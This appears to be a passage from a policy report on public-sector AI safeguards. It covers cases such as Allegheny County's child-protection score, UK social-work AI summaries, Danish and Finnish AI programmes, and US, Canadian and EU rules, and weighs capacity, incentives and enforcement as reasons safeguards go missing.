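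Whether the tool is a neural network or a list of rules makes almost no difference to the person assessed. She receives the same level of funding, and the delegate is equally unable to change it. If anything, the department has less excuse for keeping a simple tool secret. Nobody can fully explain some machine-learning models, but an official can print a set of rules, and a family with the rules and the answers could work out the result themselves. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this, but could not yet say whether outside experts could reproduce the tool's results.

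### AI notes and summaries in UK social work

British councils mostly use AI in care to help with paperwork. Some social workers record a conversation with, for example, a disabled man about what he can do for himself, and the software produces notes or a draft assessment. Others paste existing documents into a general assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot and ask for a summary. The UK government's principles for AI include fairness and accountability, and its guidance stresses human control. The necessary safeguard here is a social worker who knows the person, checks the draft against what he said, and corrects it before it goes on file.

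The reported benefits are mainly savings in time. A 2024 pilot of the note-taking tool Magic Notes in Swindon reported cutting the time spent writing up assessments by more than half. People interviewed by Lyu and colleagues also described better work–life balance and better services, but they found it hard to prove a financial return, because an hour saved does not reduce the council's budget. Staff could spend that hour with families or on a larger caseload, and a council that records only the time saved will not know which.

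Councils pay even less attention to errors. Interviewees told the researchers that councils' discussions of AI rarely cover error rates, near misses, complaints or checks for disparities between groups. One interviewee described a near miss in which a social worker used Copilot to summarise an assessment and it "called out something completely different". The interviewee said that if the social worker had not read the summary, the person being assessed might not have received the right care plan.

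The safeguard worked in this case because the social worker read the text, recognised the mistake and had the authority to correct it. But the story is second-hand, and it leaves out what the mistake was and which council was involved. It also doesn't show how often such mistakes get through, since people can report a near miss only if someone notices it. A council could find out by comparing a random sample of AI summaries with the original records.

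Several interviewees wanted to keep AI out of decisions altogether. One said it should not make decisions on matters such as benefit payments. Using AI to write summaries technically follows that rule, since a human still decides, but the software determines what information that person sees. If it leaves out that a man cannot use the stairs at night, a manager who reads only the summary may make a decision that fits the summary but not his situation. The risk is greatest when the manager has never met him.

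The researchers also found a "liability mismatch" in services for children with special needs, where the people formally responsible for overseeing AI may lack the power to do so. A social worker who signs an assessment answers for its contents but may have had no say in which software her council bought. The study does not include the people whose lives the software summarised. A simple first step would be to show each person the finished notes and ask whether they are right. Some could not answer, but many could, and they would notice errors that everyone else would miss.

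### A child-protection risk model in Pennsylvania

Child protection officials can make a terrible mistake by leaving a child with a violent parent or by taking one from a loving family. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When somebody reports suspected abuse or neglect, the software searches the county's records on the family and produces a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the estimated chance that the authorities will place the child in foster care within two years. A call screener then decides, with a supervisor, whether to investigate. The highest scores lead to an investigation unless a supervisor waives it.

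The county promised that the score would support its staff's judgement without replacing it, and commissioned an ethical review before the launch. The tool is older than any US national AI strategy, so these commitments were the county's own. To keep them, the county needed staff who could recognise a bad score and felt free to reject it.

In early tests, given one child who later went into foster care and one who did not, the model scored the first higher about three times in four. This makes its scores useful but far from certain. The model also predicts whether the authorities will remove a child, which is not the same as predicting abuse. If officials have been too quick to remove children from poor families, the model can be accurate partly because it predicts that bias. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks adds in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that families who rely on public services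 leave more records for the software to find than families who pay for private help.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about the tool and racial disparities, but these can both be true because they concern different stages of the process. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, calculated that if the county had followed the scores alone, the share of reports that led to an investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With staff making the decisions, the difference was 9 points. An evaluation for the county by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) found that introducing the tool had reduced racial disparities at a later stage, when officials decide after an investigation whether to open a case.

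A temporary technical fault, which made the software show some wrong scores, provided an unusually good test of human oversight. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared these scores with the ones staff should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where rejecting it needed a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the family's history, and they could act on their doubts. An Australian delegate with the same doubts about a funding level would have had to approve it.

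The safeguard was less useful to families who wanted to challenge a score themselves. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that families and their lawyers could not see the scores, so they could not tell what part the tool had played in an investigation. The same year, Stapleton and colleagues held workshops with parents and others affected by child-welfare systems. Participants feared that predictive models would make existing problems worse, and many wanted the authorities to put more effort into helping families and less into watching them.

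Weeks after the Associated Press report, Oregon announced that it would stop using a similar tool it had built, inspired by Allegheny County's. Allegheny County kept its tool, and in 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining concerns that the tool might discriminate against disabled parents.

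## Lack of capacity as an explanation

Councils, hospitals and ministries often blame a missing safeguard on a lack of people, money or time. The explanation has three premises:

1. Safeguards such as bias audits and human oversight need skilled staff, good data, money and time.
2. The bodies that deploy AI lack some of these.
3. That lack is why their safeguards are missing.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and the second is often true. The third is harder to establish, because it implies that the safeguard would exist if the body had more capacity. A hospital with no data scientist may have skipped the bias audit because it had nobody to do one, or because nobody asked for one.

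### Four kinds of capacity

Different shortages tend to produce different gaps, as the triage tool illustrates.

| Shortage | What it might look like in the hospital | Most likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Nobody can run a bias audit, or nurses confirm results they cannot judge | Missing safeguard or symbolic compliance |
| Data and IT | The records are too patchy for the tool to work, or leave out patients' language, so auditors cannot compare groups | Non-deployment, or a contrary outcome that nobody detects |
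| Money | A grant pays for the tool but not for the audit, or ends before the tool is ready | Missing safeguard or non-deployment |
| Authority to coordinate | The tool needs records from another agency, and nobody can order that agency to share them | Non-deployment, or safeguards that differ between hospitals |

A hospital with enough money can hire staff and buy equipment, but it cannot buy authority, which only a ministry or parliament can grant.

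"Capacity" also needs a narrow definition. If a ministry that never wanted an audit can be said to "lack the capacity to prioritise" it, every failure becomes a lack of capacity and no evidence could count against the explanation. Researchers should therefore assess capacity by things they can establish before they know the outcome, such as staff numbers, budgets, the state of the records and legal powers.

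### The same audit in different settings

Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*, reviewed studies of how public bodies put AI principles into practice. They found 1,301 documents, and kept 89 after reading the abstracts and 21 after reading the full texts. The 21 studies describe 75 interventions, including audits, training, ethics boards and software that explains a system's output.

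The reviewers used realist synthesis, a method for explaining why an intervention works in one place and fails in another. For each intervention, they recorded its setting, the response it triggered and its outcome. Workforce capacity and literacy was the feature of the setting that came up most often, with 33 mentions, followed by organisational structures and roles, with 23.

Audits had opposite results in different settings. In a Spanish study and a Dutch one, where regulation was stronger and organisations more capable, audits led to real compliance and supported accountability and fairness. However, they also added work or shifted responsibility to outsiders. In a Finnish study of a fragmented organisation, audits led to symbolic compliance. Outsiders could see more of the system, but nobody became more accountable for it.

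This contrast only partly supports the capacity explanation, because the Spanish and Dutch bodies had firmer rules as well as more capacity. The reviewers found that the results of legal and policy measures, including audits, depended mainly on the clarity and enforcement of the rules and on organisational culture and structure. Workforce capacity was the main influence on internal measures such as training and ethics boards (11 cases) and on technical measures (7 cases). Skills may therefore affect whether staff can use a safeguard more than whether their organisation takes an audit seriously.

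Limited capacity also affected how systems were designed. In five cases from such settings, only one design choice worked as intended, which was anonymising data to protect privacy. The other four led to unfairness. In a Danish case, for example, developers moved a model from finance to health care without adapting it.

The 33 mentions show how often capacity came up, not how much difference it made. The original studies seldom explained why a measure had worked or failed, so the reviewers often had to infer the reason. Nine of the 21 studies cover Nordic countries, and only two, from India and Colombia, focus on poorer countries, where shortages are probably worse.

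### National rules, local staff

In the United Kingdom, central government writes the principles for AI, but councils deliver most day-to-day public services. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees cited the government's 2025 review of its digital services, which found that only 2% of local public-sector staff had a background in digital work, data or technology, compared with 6% across the whole public sector.

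These percentages are only a rough guide to who could protect people from a faulty AI system. Many digital specialists maintain networks or websites and have never audited an algorithm, while a council with few specialists can hire a consultant. But a council that struggles to staff its existing systems is unlikely to have someone free to test a new one.

Central government makes the shortage of capacity worse by largely leaving each sector, council and school to work out what the UK's non-statutory principles require. Interviewees considered data-protection and equality impact assessments the main defence against unsafe use of AI, but one said that best practice "is only for councils with a certain amount of capacity". A disabled child may therefore be better protected in one district than in the next, although the same national principles apply in both. Keeping rules up to date also takes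 work, because a new model can make a council's AI policy obsolete within a week of its completion.

Local bodies also duplicate one another's efforts. AI Sweden's *Unique overview of AI initiatives in Swedish municipalities* (2024) counted just over 1,000 initiatives across 290 municipalities. Most were small and uncoordinated, and many municipalities were working on similar projects. If each municipality has to review the law and test for bias on its own, the country needs far more specialists than if they shared the work.

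### Denmark's signature projects

Denmark offers a more direct test, because a national fund paid local bodies to try AI and an evaluation then examined what had stopped them. The country's AI strategy promised a human-centric approach with privacy, security and transparency, according to *U4SSC Case study Copenhagen, Denmark*, a report from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Between 2020 and 2022 the fund supported 40 "signature projects", 20 in municipalities and 20 in the regions, which run the hospitals. All the regional projects were in health.

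*Evaluering af AI-signaturprojekter* (2024), by Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, gives the status of the country's AI signature projects in spring 2024. Of the 22 finished projects, six (27%) were in routine use and 16 had not reached it. Another 18 were still running, three of which were already in operation or being monitored. The fund behind the projects was also meant to teach public bodies about the limits of AI, so some failures were to be expected.

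Of the 16 unused projects, four stopped mainly for legal reasons and four because the system did not perform well enough. The other eight had problems with resources, data or organisation. On these figures, lack of capacity was the main obstacle in about half of the cases, though the categories overlap. In Aarhus, the municipality chose for legal reasons not to combine certain data, so its model could not use all the records that caseworkers could see and added too little value. The evaluation counts this as poor performance, although the law was part of the cause.

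The Danish municipality of Køge had a working tool for estimating which people receiving home care were likely to go into hospital within 30 days, but could not use it. The tool predicted about half of the admissions, and about 80% of its predictions were correct. However, it profiled people, which the data protection authority regards as especially intrusive, and the project team could not find a clear enough basis for this in Danish law. More data scientists would not have helped, because the permission had to come from national legislation. Some residents may have lost a chance to avoid hospital, but the safeguard against profiling without a legal basis worked.

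The six projects in use were in legally simpler areas, such as administration and the environment. One produced software that works out how many vehicles a municipality needs, and 12 public bodies now use it. Aarhus used it to cut its home-care fleet by 13 cars, or 30%. By contrast, Køge's AI for spotting illness in home care did not reach routine use.

Participants complained of a mismatch between national ambitions and the guidance they received from central authorities. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen reports that lawyers in individual organisations often had to interpret the rules from scratch. The evaluation recommends central help in identifying "green zones", meaning uses that are clearly legal. It also suggests binding answers to legal questions, like those Danes can already get about tax. With a single national answer, 98 municipalities would not each have to pay for their own.

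The people who ran the projects supplied these reasons themselves, and it is easier to blame unclear law than poor planning. The results are also about why systems were not deployed, so they do not show whether the six systems in use had the safeguards they needed. Only 29% of projects reported ethical difficulties, which could mean that few had any or that few looked for them.

Lack of expertise is a weak excuse for at least one shortcoming, the scarcity of public information about the projects. A municipality can list its partners on a web page without a data scientist's help. Groth, a researcher who tried to map the projects, was surprised by how little information was public, given that taxpayers had funded them. She had yet to identify nine of the organisations involved.

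More recent figures suggest that some undeployed projects were only delayed. According to DKNYT's *Flere projekter dukker op på kommunernes AI-landkort*, a map kept by the association of Danish municipalities grew from 94 AI projects in June 2024 to 147, of which six in ten were in operation. But municipalities submit the projects themselves and may be more likely to report successes. The map also covers a different set of projects, so it does not show what became of the 18 that were still running.

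### Finland's AuroraAI

Finland's finance ministry (Valtiovarainministeriö) led a national AI programme called AuroraAI from January 2020 to December 2022. In *Implementation of the national AuroraAI programme*, the ministry promised a model "based on people's needs" in which AI would help citizens use services in an "ethically sustainable" way. The software was meant to recommend services based on what was happening in people's lives. In one planned version, a young person would answer ten questions about her life and receive suggestions for help.

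The programme had an ethics board. Tupasela, who sat on it, recounts in *Re-enchanted by AuroraAI* that people involved in the programme asked whether a state service open to private companies might recommend crystal healing to cancer patients. Developers also dropped a plan to reward users for reaching personal goals, because the government would have been deciding what counts as a good life. Gagua and colleagues credit the board with bringing different disciplines together and supporting the use of anonymised data, but say it was set up too late to have its full influence.

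The board also had very little to examine. *What we learned from AuroraAI* (2023), from the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence (FCAI), describes the problem as doing ethics around "unsettled technologies". A board can object to a system's purpose at any time, but it can't check the system for bias until developers have decided how it will work.

Tupasela writes that AuroraAI never produced a working AI system, but the programme's final report, *Kansallisen tekoälyohjelma AuroraAI:n (AuroraAI-ohjelma) loppuraportti* (Ruostetsaari, 2023), lists a recommendation engine and other components that a state agency took over for further development. Both accounts may be partly right, since an engine can run in pilots without becoming the personal assistant the planners had described. In either case, the assistant was not in routine use when the programme ended, so this was non-deployment.

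The programme spent only €9.7 million of its €11.2 million budget, so a lack of national money does not explain the gap. But independent evaluators found that municipalities had too few resources to do their part. The state company that managed the chatbot and other user interfaces could sell its services only to central government, so municipalities had to adapt the open-source code themselves.

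The evaluators also found that the goals were too general to assess properly, that the programme was inadequately steered until near the end, and that few people outside the core group knew about the results. Tupasela adds that a main contractor withdrew because its deliverables were unclear. The finance ministry led the work, but sharing personal data would also have affected health and social services and required political decisions about who was responsible for what. AuroraAI thus lacked a form of capacity, the authority to coordinate, but it also lacked a clear purpose, which is not a matter of capacity. The ethics board was set up before it had a finished system to oversee, the reverse of what happens when a hospital buys a tool and leaves the audit for later.

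### Gaps in well-resourced states

Finland and Denmark are rich and have capable administrations, yet they failed to deliver much of what they had planned. Nearly every government also reports a shortage of experts, including all nine that answered the question in the EUROSAI audit, so the shortage alone cannot explain why some require bias audits and others do not.

Better coordination may not be enough, because central authority can help a government promote AI without ensuring that anybody checks it. In *From Ethics to Action*, a master's thesis based on interviews in several countries, Paes (2023) found that Estonia stood out for its highly centralised approach to AI in the public sector, which allowed for both innovation and control over the agencies that used AI. Yet Paes concluded that Estonia could still do more to assess the ethics of its systems and make them transparent.

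Defenders of the capacity explanation can reply that national wealth is the wrong measure, because a rich state can have poor councils. The best evidence for this reply comes from comparisons within one country. In the US survey by Nong and colleagues, better-off hospitals were more likely to test their models locally, and national wealth cannot account for that difference. The capacity explanation predicts this pattern, although richer hospitals may also have had more cautious managers or lawyers. It also predicts the lower rate of implementation in the Global South, but that rate may mainly reflect poorer records.

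Lack of capacity does not explain every case. Australia's government chose to remove a safeguard, the power of home-care assessors to overrule the funding tool.

### Why tools arrive before their safeguards

A shortage of staff and money should make it harder to introduce AI as well as to check it. A hospital that cannot afford a triage tool, for example, has no need to audit one. Lack of capacity therefore cannot explain the gap without a reason why shortages hold back safeguards more than tools.

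An AI tool is often easier to obtain than to test. A vendor can sell the same product to a hundred hospitals, but each hospital has to test it on its own patients. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen notes that suppliers increasingly build AI into software that public bodies already use, so a new function may arrive with an ordinary update. General chatbots are even easier to obtain, so a lack of capacity that delays approved products can also encourage staff to use chatbots without approval.

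A lack of capacity does not explain why an organisation goes ahead when it knows that a safeguard is missing. Suppose a hospital has 60 days of specialist time a year, and that installing a tool takes 20 days and auditing it takes 40. The hospital can install and audit one tool, or install three and audit none. The shortage is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on what the hospital's managers value and what the rules allow.

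The municipality of Køge could not meet a safeguard that the law made a condition of use, so it stopped and did not deploy the tool. Where a safeguard is only recommended, an organisation with the same difficulty can deploy the tool without it. Capacity limits how much an organisation can do, but does not determine whether it leaves out the safeguard or the tool.

### Training that increases reliance

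A lack of skills may not fully explain poor oversight, since training does not always improve it. Gagua and colleagues found studies from the United States, Finland and the United Kingdom in which training made staff rely more on AI and weakened their oversight of it. People who learn how a system works may come to trust it too much, a tendency known as automation bias. In Sweden, ethics training often failed to change how staff supervised systems.

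Other programmes had better results. In studies from India, the Netherlands and Finland, training helped staff to interpret a system's output. The Finnish study also linked training to stronger professional judgement where roles were better defined. The content of the training probably matters as well. A course that includes cases a triage tool got wrong, and not just how to use it quickly, teaches nurses when to doubt it. Hospitals could compare courses with and without such cases by counting how many planted errors nurses catch before and after each.

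Hiring more technical experts can also have a drawback. Gagua and colleagues describe a "code-level bureaucracy", in which developers make decisions about fairness when they write the software, and people who know the service have less influence. If a hospital hires three data scientists but gives its nurses no say in an AI tool, it may end up with less human oversight despite its added technical skills.

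### What remains of the explanation

Lack of capacity explains well why AI systems are not deployed, especially if capacity includes the authority to share data and settle legal questions. It also plausibly explains why safeguards vary between rich and poor hospitals or between large and small councils. It is much less convincing when the missing safeguard requires few resources, such as telling patients that a hospital uses AI, or when a government has removed a safeguard that its staff were able to operate.

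In the many cases between these extremes, a ministry could test this explanation by offering hospitals a free bias audit of their triage tools, carried out by a national team. If most hospitals accepted and then corrected the faults, a lack of capacity had probably held them back. If they declined, or accepted and left the faults in place, the ministry would have to look for another cause.

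## Weak incentives and weak enforcement as explanations

According to the incentives explanation, ministers, officials and managers cut safeguards first when time or money runs short because they get credit for launching AI systems and saving money, while the harm from a missing safeguard falls on patients, pupils or benefit claimants, often years later. Weak enforcement would explain why they can do this without consequences. A hospital that turns down a free bias audit, for example, has the capacity for one, but its managers may have decided that they had more to lose from it than to gain.

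### Why a reasonable manager might skip an audit

Suppose the hospital's triage tool will save £200,000 a year. A bias audit costs £50,000 and delays the launch by six months, which costs another £100,000 in lost savings. The audit has a 20% chance of catching a fault that would otherwise do £1 million of harm. On average, it prevents £200,000 of harm at a cost of £150,000, so it is worth doing. But if the hospital bears only a tenth of the harm, through complaints and compensation, the audit saves it just £20,000, and a manager who considers only the hospital's accounts will skip it.

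A fine could change the decision, but it would have to be large. The hospital is £130,000 better off without the audit, so if inspectors catch one missing audit in ten, the fine must exceed £1.3 million. That money would come out of patient care. The ministry would do better to ban hospitals from switching the tool on until an inspector has seen the audit. Real managers also care about patients and their own professional standing, so this calculation makes most of them look worse than they are. Still, a gap between policy and practice can arise this way even if nobody is careless or insincere.

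### What governments ask for and count

Signals from political leaders favour speed. As UK prime minister, Keir Starmer called AI the "defining opportunity of our generation", according to *The harms are here*, an article by the British human rights group Liberty. The White House has told departments to remove any bureaucratic obstacles that might slow adoption, and its action plan has the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

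At the next level down in the US government, every federal agency must appoint a chief AI officer. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the rules for agencies from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, makes this official responsible for promoting AI and overseeing compliance with the safeguards, and allows the official to waive them. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes a White House fact sheet that describes the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". At first, few of them had much time or money for the job. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that 89% of the 80 officers whom agencies had publicly named by October 2024 already had another main post. About two-thirds of agencies had not specifically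 asked for AI funding in their budget requests for 2025.

Budget cuts make it harder to maintain safeguards that need staff. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas would let AI agents do the work and report back, with minimal access rights and continuous monitoring. This is one official's view, and a customs adviser at the same event defended human oversight.

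The government had chosen to reduce its workforce while asking for more AI, which may have contributed to the lack of capacity Rojas seems to describe. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), the cuts of early 2025 may have removed many recently hired AI specialists, because staff on probation are easier to dismiss. A staff shortage can therefore be a result of the incentives rather than a competing explanation.

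Officials also respond to what their superiors measure. Of the six governments in the EUROSAI audit that named their measures of success, five included efficiency and two included accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that the rewards for launching AI projects are not so large. Brookings interviewed current and former federal technologists, who described a hierarchical and risk-averse workplace where people without a supportive boss tend to choose conventional tools. Among AI uses whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% were still pilots or had not been deployed, whereas one would expect more launches if they were so well rewarded.

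The two findings are consistent if officials fear visible failure more than hidden harm. An official gets blamed when a new system crashes in public, but usually not for skipping the bias audit on a system that seems to work. The same official can therefore be slow to launch systems and careless about auditing them. All this evidence is indirect, however. It shows what governments ask for and count, but not why a particular official skipped a particular safeguard.

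### Whether efficiency serves people

In September 2026 Open Rights Group published a critique of UK policy by Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott, a human rights researcher. He argues that the state appears to be adopting AI mainly to boost economic performance and innovation, and that there is little sign that developers take data protection, equality and human rights law into account. The government has claimed that AI could help the public sector save £45 billion to £87 billion a year. Open Rights Group considers such gains unproven, and warns that errors, legal challenges and the cost of human oversight could leave taxpayers worse off.

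The cost of oversight matters most for the incentive argument. If a department has already counted the staff time it expects to save, every hour staff spend checking the system's results makes the project look less successful. Liberty adds that AI appeals to governments because public services are struggling and there is little money to fix them.

Both are campaign groups, and some of their claims go beyond their evidence. Open Rights Group says that public-sector AI benefits "Big Tech not the public", but contract values and partnerships with technology companies cannot show whether patients or pupils are better off. A government can also want growth and still respect rights.

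Defenders of efficiency can reply that it also serves people, because long queues harm those who wait in them. One office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) received hundreds of forms a day raising concerns about the safety of children it had released from its care, and a backlog built up because it had too few staff to read them. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* reports that the office plans to have AI extract the key facts. Reading the forms faster could matter more to a child in danger than any statement of principles.

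The budget office makes the same case in its rules, which require agencies to consider the effects of *not* using AI as well as those of using it. This requirement is fair, but it supports a faster system only if the system gets the facts right. If the software leaves out the sentence that mentions violence, the agency will clear its backlog but overlook a child at risk. Efficiency is therefore a reason to test such a tool as well as to deploy it.

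### Three US laws that agencies often ignored

If commitments without sanctions are optional, making them legally binding should help. Early US experience was discouraging. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, checked 45 requirements from two executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020. Searching public sources in late 2022, they could confirm that the government had met about 27% of them. It had missed the deadline for 16%, and the status of the other 58% was unclear. (The headings of the study's summary table appear to be reversed, which makes it look as if the government had met two-thirds of the Act's requirements. In fact it had met none of the four that had a deadline.)

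An agency may have met a requirement without publishing evidence of it, so an "unclear" result does not mean the agency ignored the requirement. But some requirements were to publish information. Only five of 41 agencies had posted a plan for regulating AI, and the Department of Energy had written "None" in every section of its plan. Nearly half of the agencies known to use machine learning had not published an inventory of their AI systems.

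The researchers blamed a shortage of expertise, leadership and staff, and orders that were vague about which agencies they covered. The rules had the force of law, but an agency that ignored them faced no obvious penalty.

Compliance later improved. By October 2024, 30 of 35 large agencies (86%) had published either a plan for complying with the Biden administration's AI rules or a statement that they did not use AI. The earlier figure of 12% covered different documents and a different group of agencies, so the two are only roughly comparable. The White House was paying much closer attention by October 2024, which suggests that supervision can work without fines. However, it was better at getting agencies to file plans than at getting them to specify safeguards. Wang and colleagues found 42 agencies that had filed plans. Of these, 25 said they were developing guidance on generative AI, but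 only 14 specified safeguards and nine explained how the safeguards would work.

### The 2025 rules for high-impact AI

The Trump administration replaced those rules in April 2025 but kept much of their structure. AI counts as "high-impact" when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. For each such use, the agency must:

- test the system before deployment and assess its likely impact
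- monitor it for harm and have a fail-safe
- train the people who operate it
- give those affected a way to appeal, and users a way to comment.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the requirements. This is a stronger sanction than a fine because it removes the benefit of skipping a safeguard. But each agency is responsible for enforcing it on itself. The rules create no rights for the public, so a veteran cannot rely on them in court if a hospital uses an untested system.

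The deadline had an effect in some agencies. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals, completed the compliance entries for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, including AI that assists with colonoscopies and breast examinations, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short.

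Other agencies missed the deadline, including HHS and the departments of Justice and Homeland Security, which had posted no update when FedScoop checked. NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, concluded that Homeland Security had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

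Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Most agencies compiled those inventories before the deadline. A blank entry does not prove that a safeguard is missing, but it leaves people outside the agency unable to check.

A chief AI officer who cannot meet a requirement may waive it if the officer determines in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and renew it every year. Agencies have rarely used this option. One of the few waivers FedScoop found was for a national laboratory's document-search tool, which the Department of Energy did not even class as high-impact.

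Agencies can more easily avoid the requirements by deciding that a system is not high-impact, which removes all of them at once. Between 2024 and 2025, agencies took the higher-risk label off 32 uses, nine of them in law enforcement at the Department of Justice, and added it to eight. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* separately counts 110 uses that the rules presume to be high-impact but that agencies have exempted.

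Some of these decisions may be correct, since a general office assistant need not make decisions about people. The differences between departments are harder to accept. High-impact uses make up 59% of the inventory at Veterans Affairs but less than 1% at HHS, which lists two out of nearly 450 uses. HHS mostly funds and regulates care rather than providing it, which could partly explain the difference.

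The tool for reading concerns about children's safety is one example. In 2024 HHS listed a very similar tool that would also recommend which forms staff should deal with first, and labelled it as affecting safety. The 2025 entry does not mention ranking, and HHS says the tool only extracts facts. But staff who work from those facts depend on the tool to extract them correctly, whoever makes the final decision.

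In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, extended this reasoning to job applications. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that OPM considers AI used to evaluate applicants generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result. But the budget office had already written that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. An agency can now avoid testing a system by promising careful human review, though without testing or monitoring it has little evidence that the review is careful.

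Inspectors general can challenge such decisions, but the agency decides whether to follow their recommendations. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses in its inventory, and that its inspector general told it in September 2026 to classify its AI uses better.

### Canada's impact assessment

Canada has had binding rules for longer. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019, applies to federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, such as whether somebody qualifies for employment insurance. Its main safeguard, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, works as follows:

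1. The department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the score depends on the system's design, algorithm and data, the type of decision and its impact.
2. The score places the system in one of four impact levels. A department with enough protective measures gets a deduction.
3. The level determines the safeguards. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision.
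4. The department publishes the result before it starts using the system.
5. It repeats the assessment if the system's functions or scope change. Security patches do not count as a change, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains.

The requirement to publish before launch is the best feature, because it applies while the department still wants to launch the system. The scoring is easier to exploit. The deduction can move a system just inside the third level down to the second, where a human no longer has to make the final decision. By default, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme seeking the system is also responsible for the assessment. In November 2024, the government drafted a change that would require departments to approve the assessment as well as complete and publish it.

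*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) names the federal employment and transport agencies, Veterans Affairs and the national police among those that have completed the assessment. These examples do not give a compliance rate, which would require a count of all the systems that need an assessment. If a department wrongly decides that its system is out of scope, it publishes nothing, and readers cannot detect the omission from a list of published assessments.

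The Directive also does little for most patients and pupils, because the provinces run most hospitals and schools. Canada has no general AI law to fill the gap. According to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026), an AI bill lapsed before the 2025 election, and the privacy bill of June 2026 deliberately leaves AI out, although it sets some duties for automated decisions.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act reaches much further into health, education and public benefits. Companies that supply a high-risk system must control its risks, train it on suitable data, keep technical records and design it so a person can oversee it. A hospital or school that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Some public bodies must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights.

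In the rights assessment, the public body describes how and for how long it will use the system, which people the system will affect and what harm they might suffer. It also sets out who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then notifies the national authority that supervises the market. The table applies these duties to systems like those in the earlier chapters.

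| High-risk system used by a public body | Rights assessment before first use? | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Triage of emergency patients | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Marking, admissions or exam monitoring | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Eligibility for public benefits | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in a medical device, such as software that reads mammograms | No | 2 August 2028 |

The duties for the first three kinds of system were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for medical devices a year later. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* shows that the changes cover the whole part of the Act that contains the rights assessment. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies need were not ready.

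Lawmakers moved the date openly and gave a reason, so a hospital that has no rights assessment for its triage tool is not in breach of this duty today. But the hospital can keep using the tool, and its patients will wait 16 months longer for the protection. A company that had prepared for August 2026 gained no advantage over one that had not, which may make managers less inclined to prepare for the next deadline.

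The amendments also strengthened the rules in some respects. They added two prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that they also broadened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The change on bias could help hospitals that want to compare results between ethnic groups but fear that data protection law forbids it.

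Enforcement against public bodies may still be uneven, because the Act lets each country decide whether and how much to fine its own authorities. A school in one country could be fined for a breach that would carry no fine in another.

### Rules that produce paperwork or delay

Critics of binding rules can point to the Department of Energy's page of "None" as evidence that rules produce symbolic compliance. ACUS (2024), the US government's adviser on administrative procedure, warned that risk assessments depend heavily on the "spirit" in which agencies carry them out. *How Do We Prepare the Government for AI?*, from the free-market Mercatus Center, goes further and blames bureaucratic process for systems that follow rules instead of achieving policy goals.

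This is a good argument against rules that officials can satisfy by filling in a form, but a weaker one against rules that somebody can test. An inspector can run a hundred past cases through a triage tool, or count how often nurses correct its mistakes, and the hospital cannot fake the results with a well-written document. Such inspections cost more than reading forms, so a government could inspect a random sample of systems.

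Strict rules can also hold back useful systems, and the delay can harm the people the rules are meant to protect. Adam Starr, the chief information officer at the Office of Personnel Management, complained that "overly cautious" agencies treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. The federal rules partly address this concern by exempting limited pilots if the chief AI officer approves them and, where possible, people can opt out.

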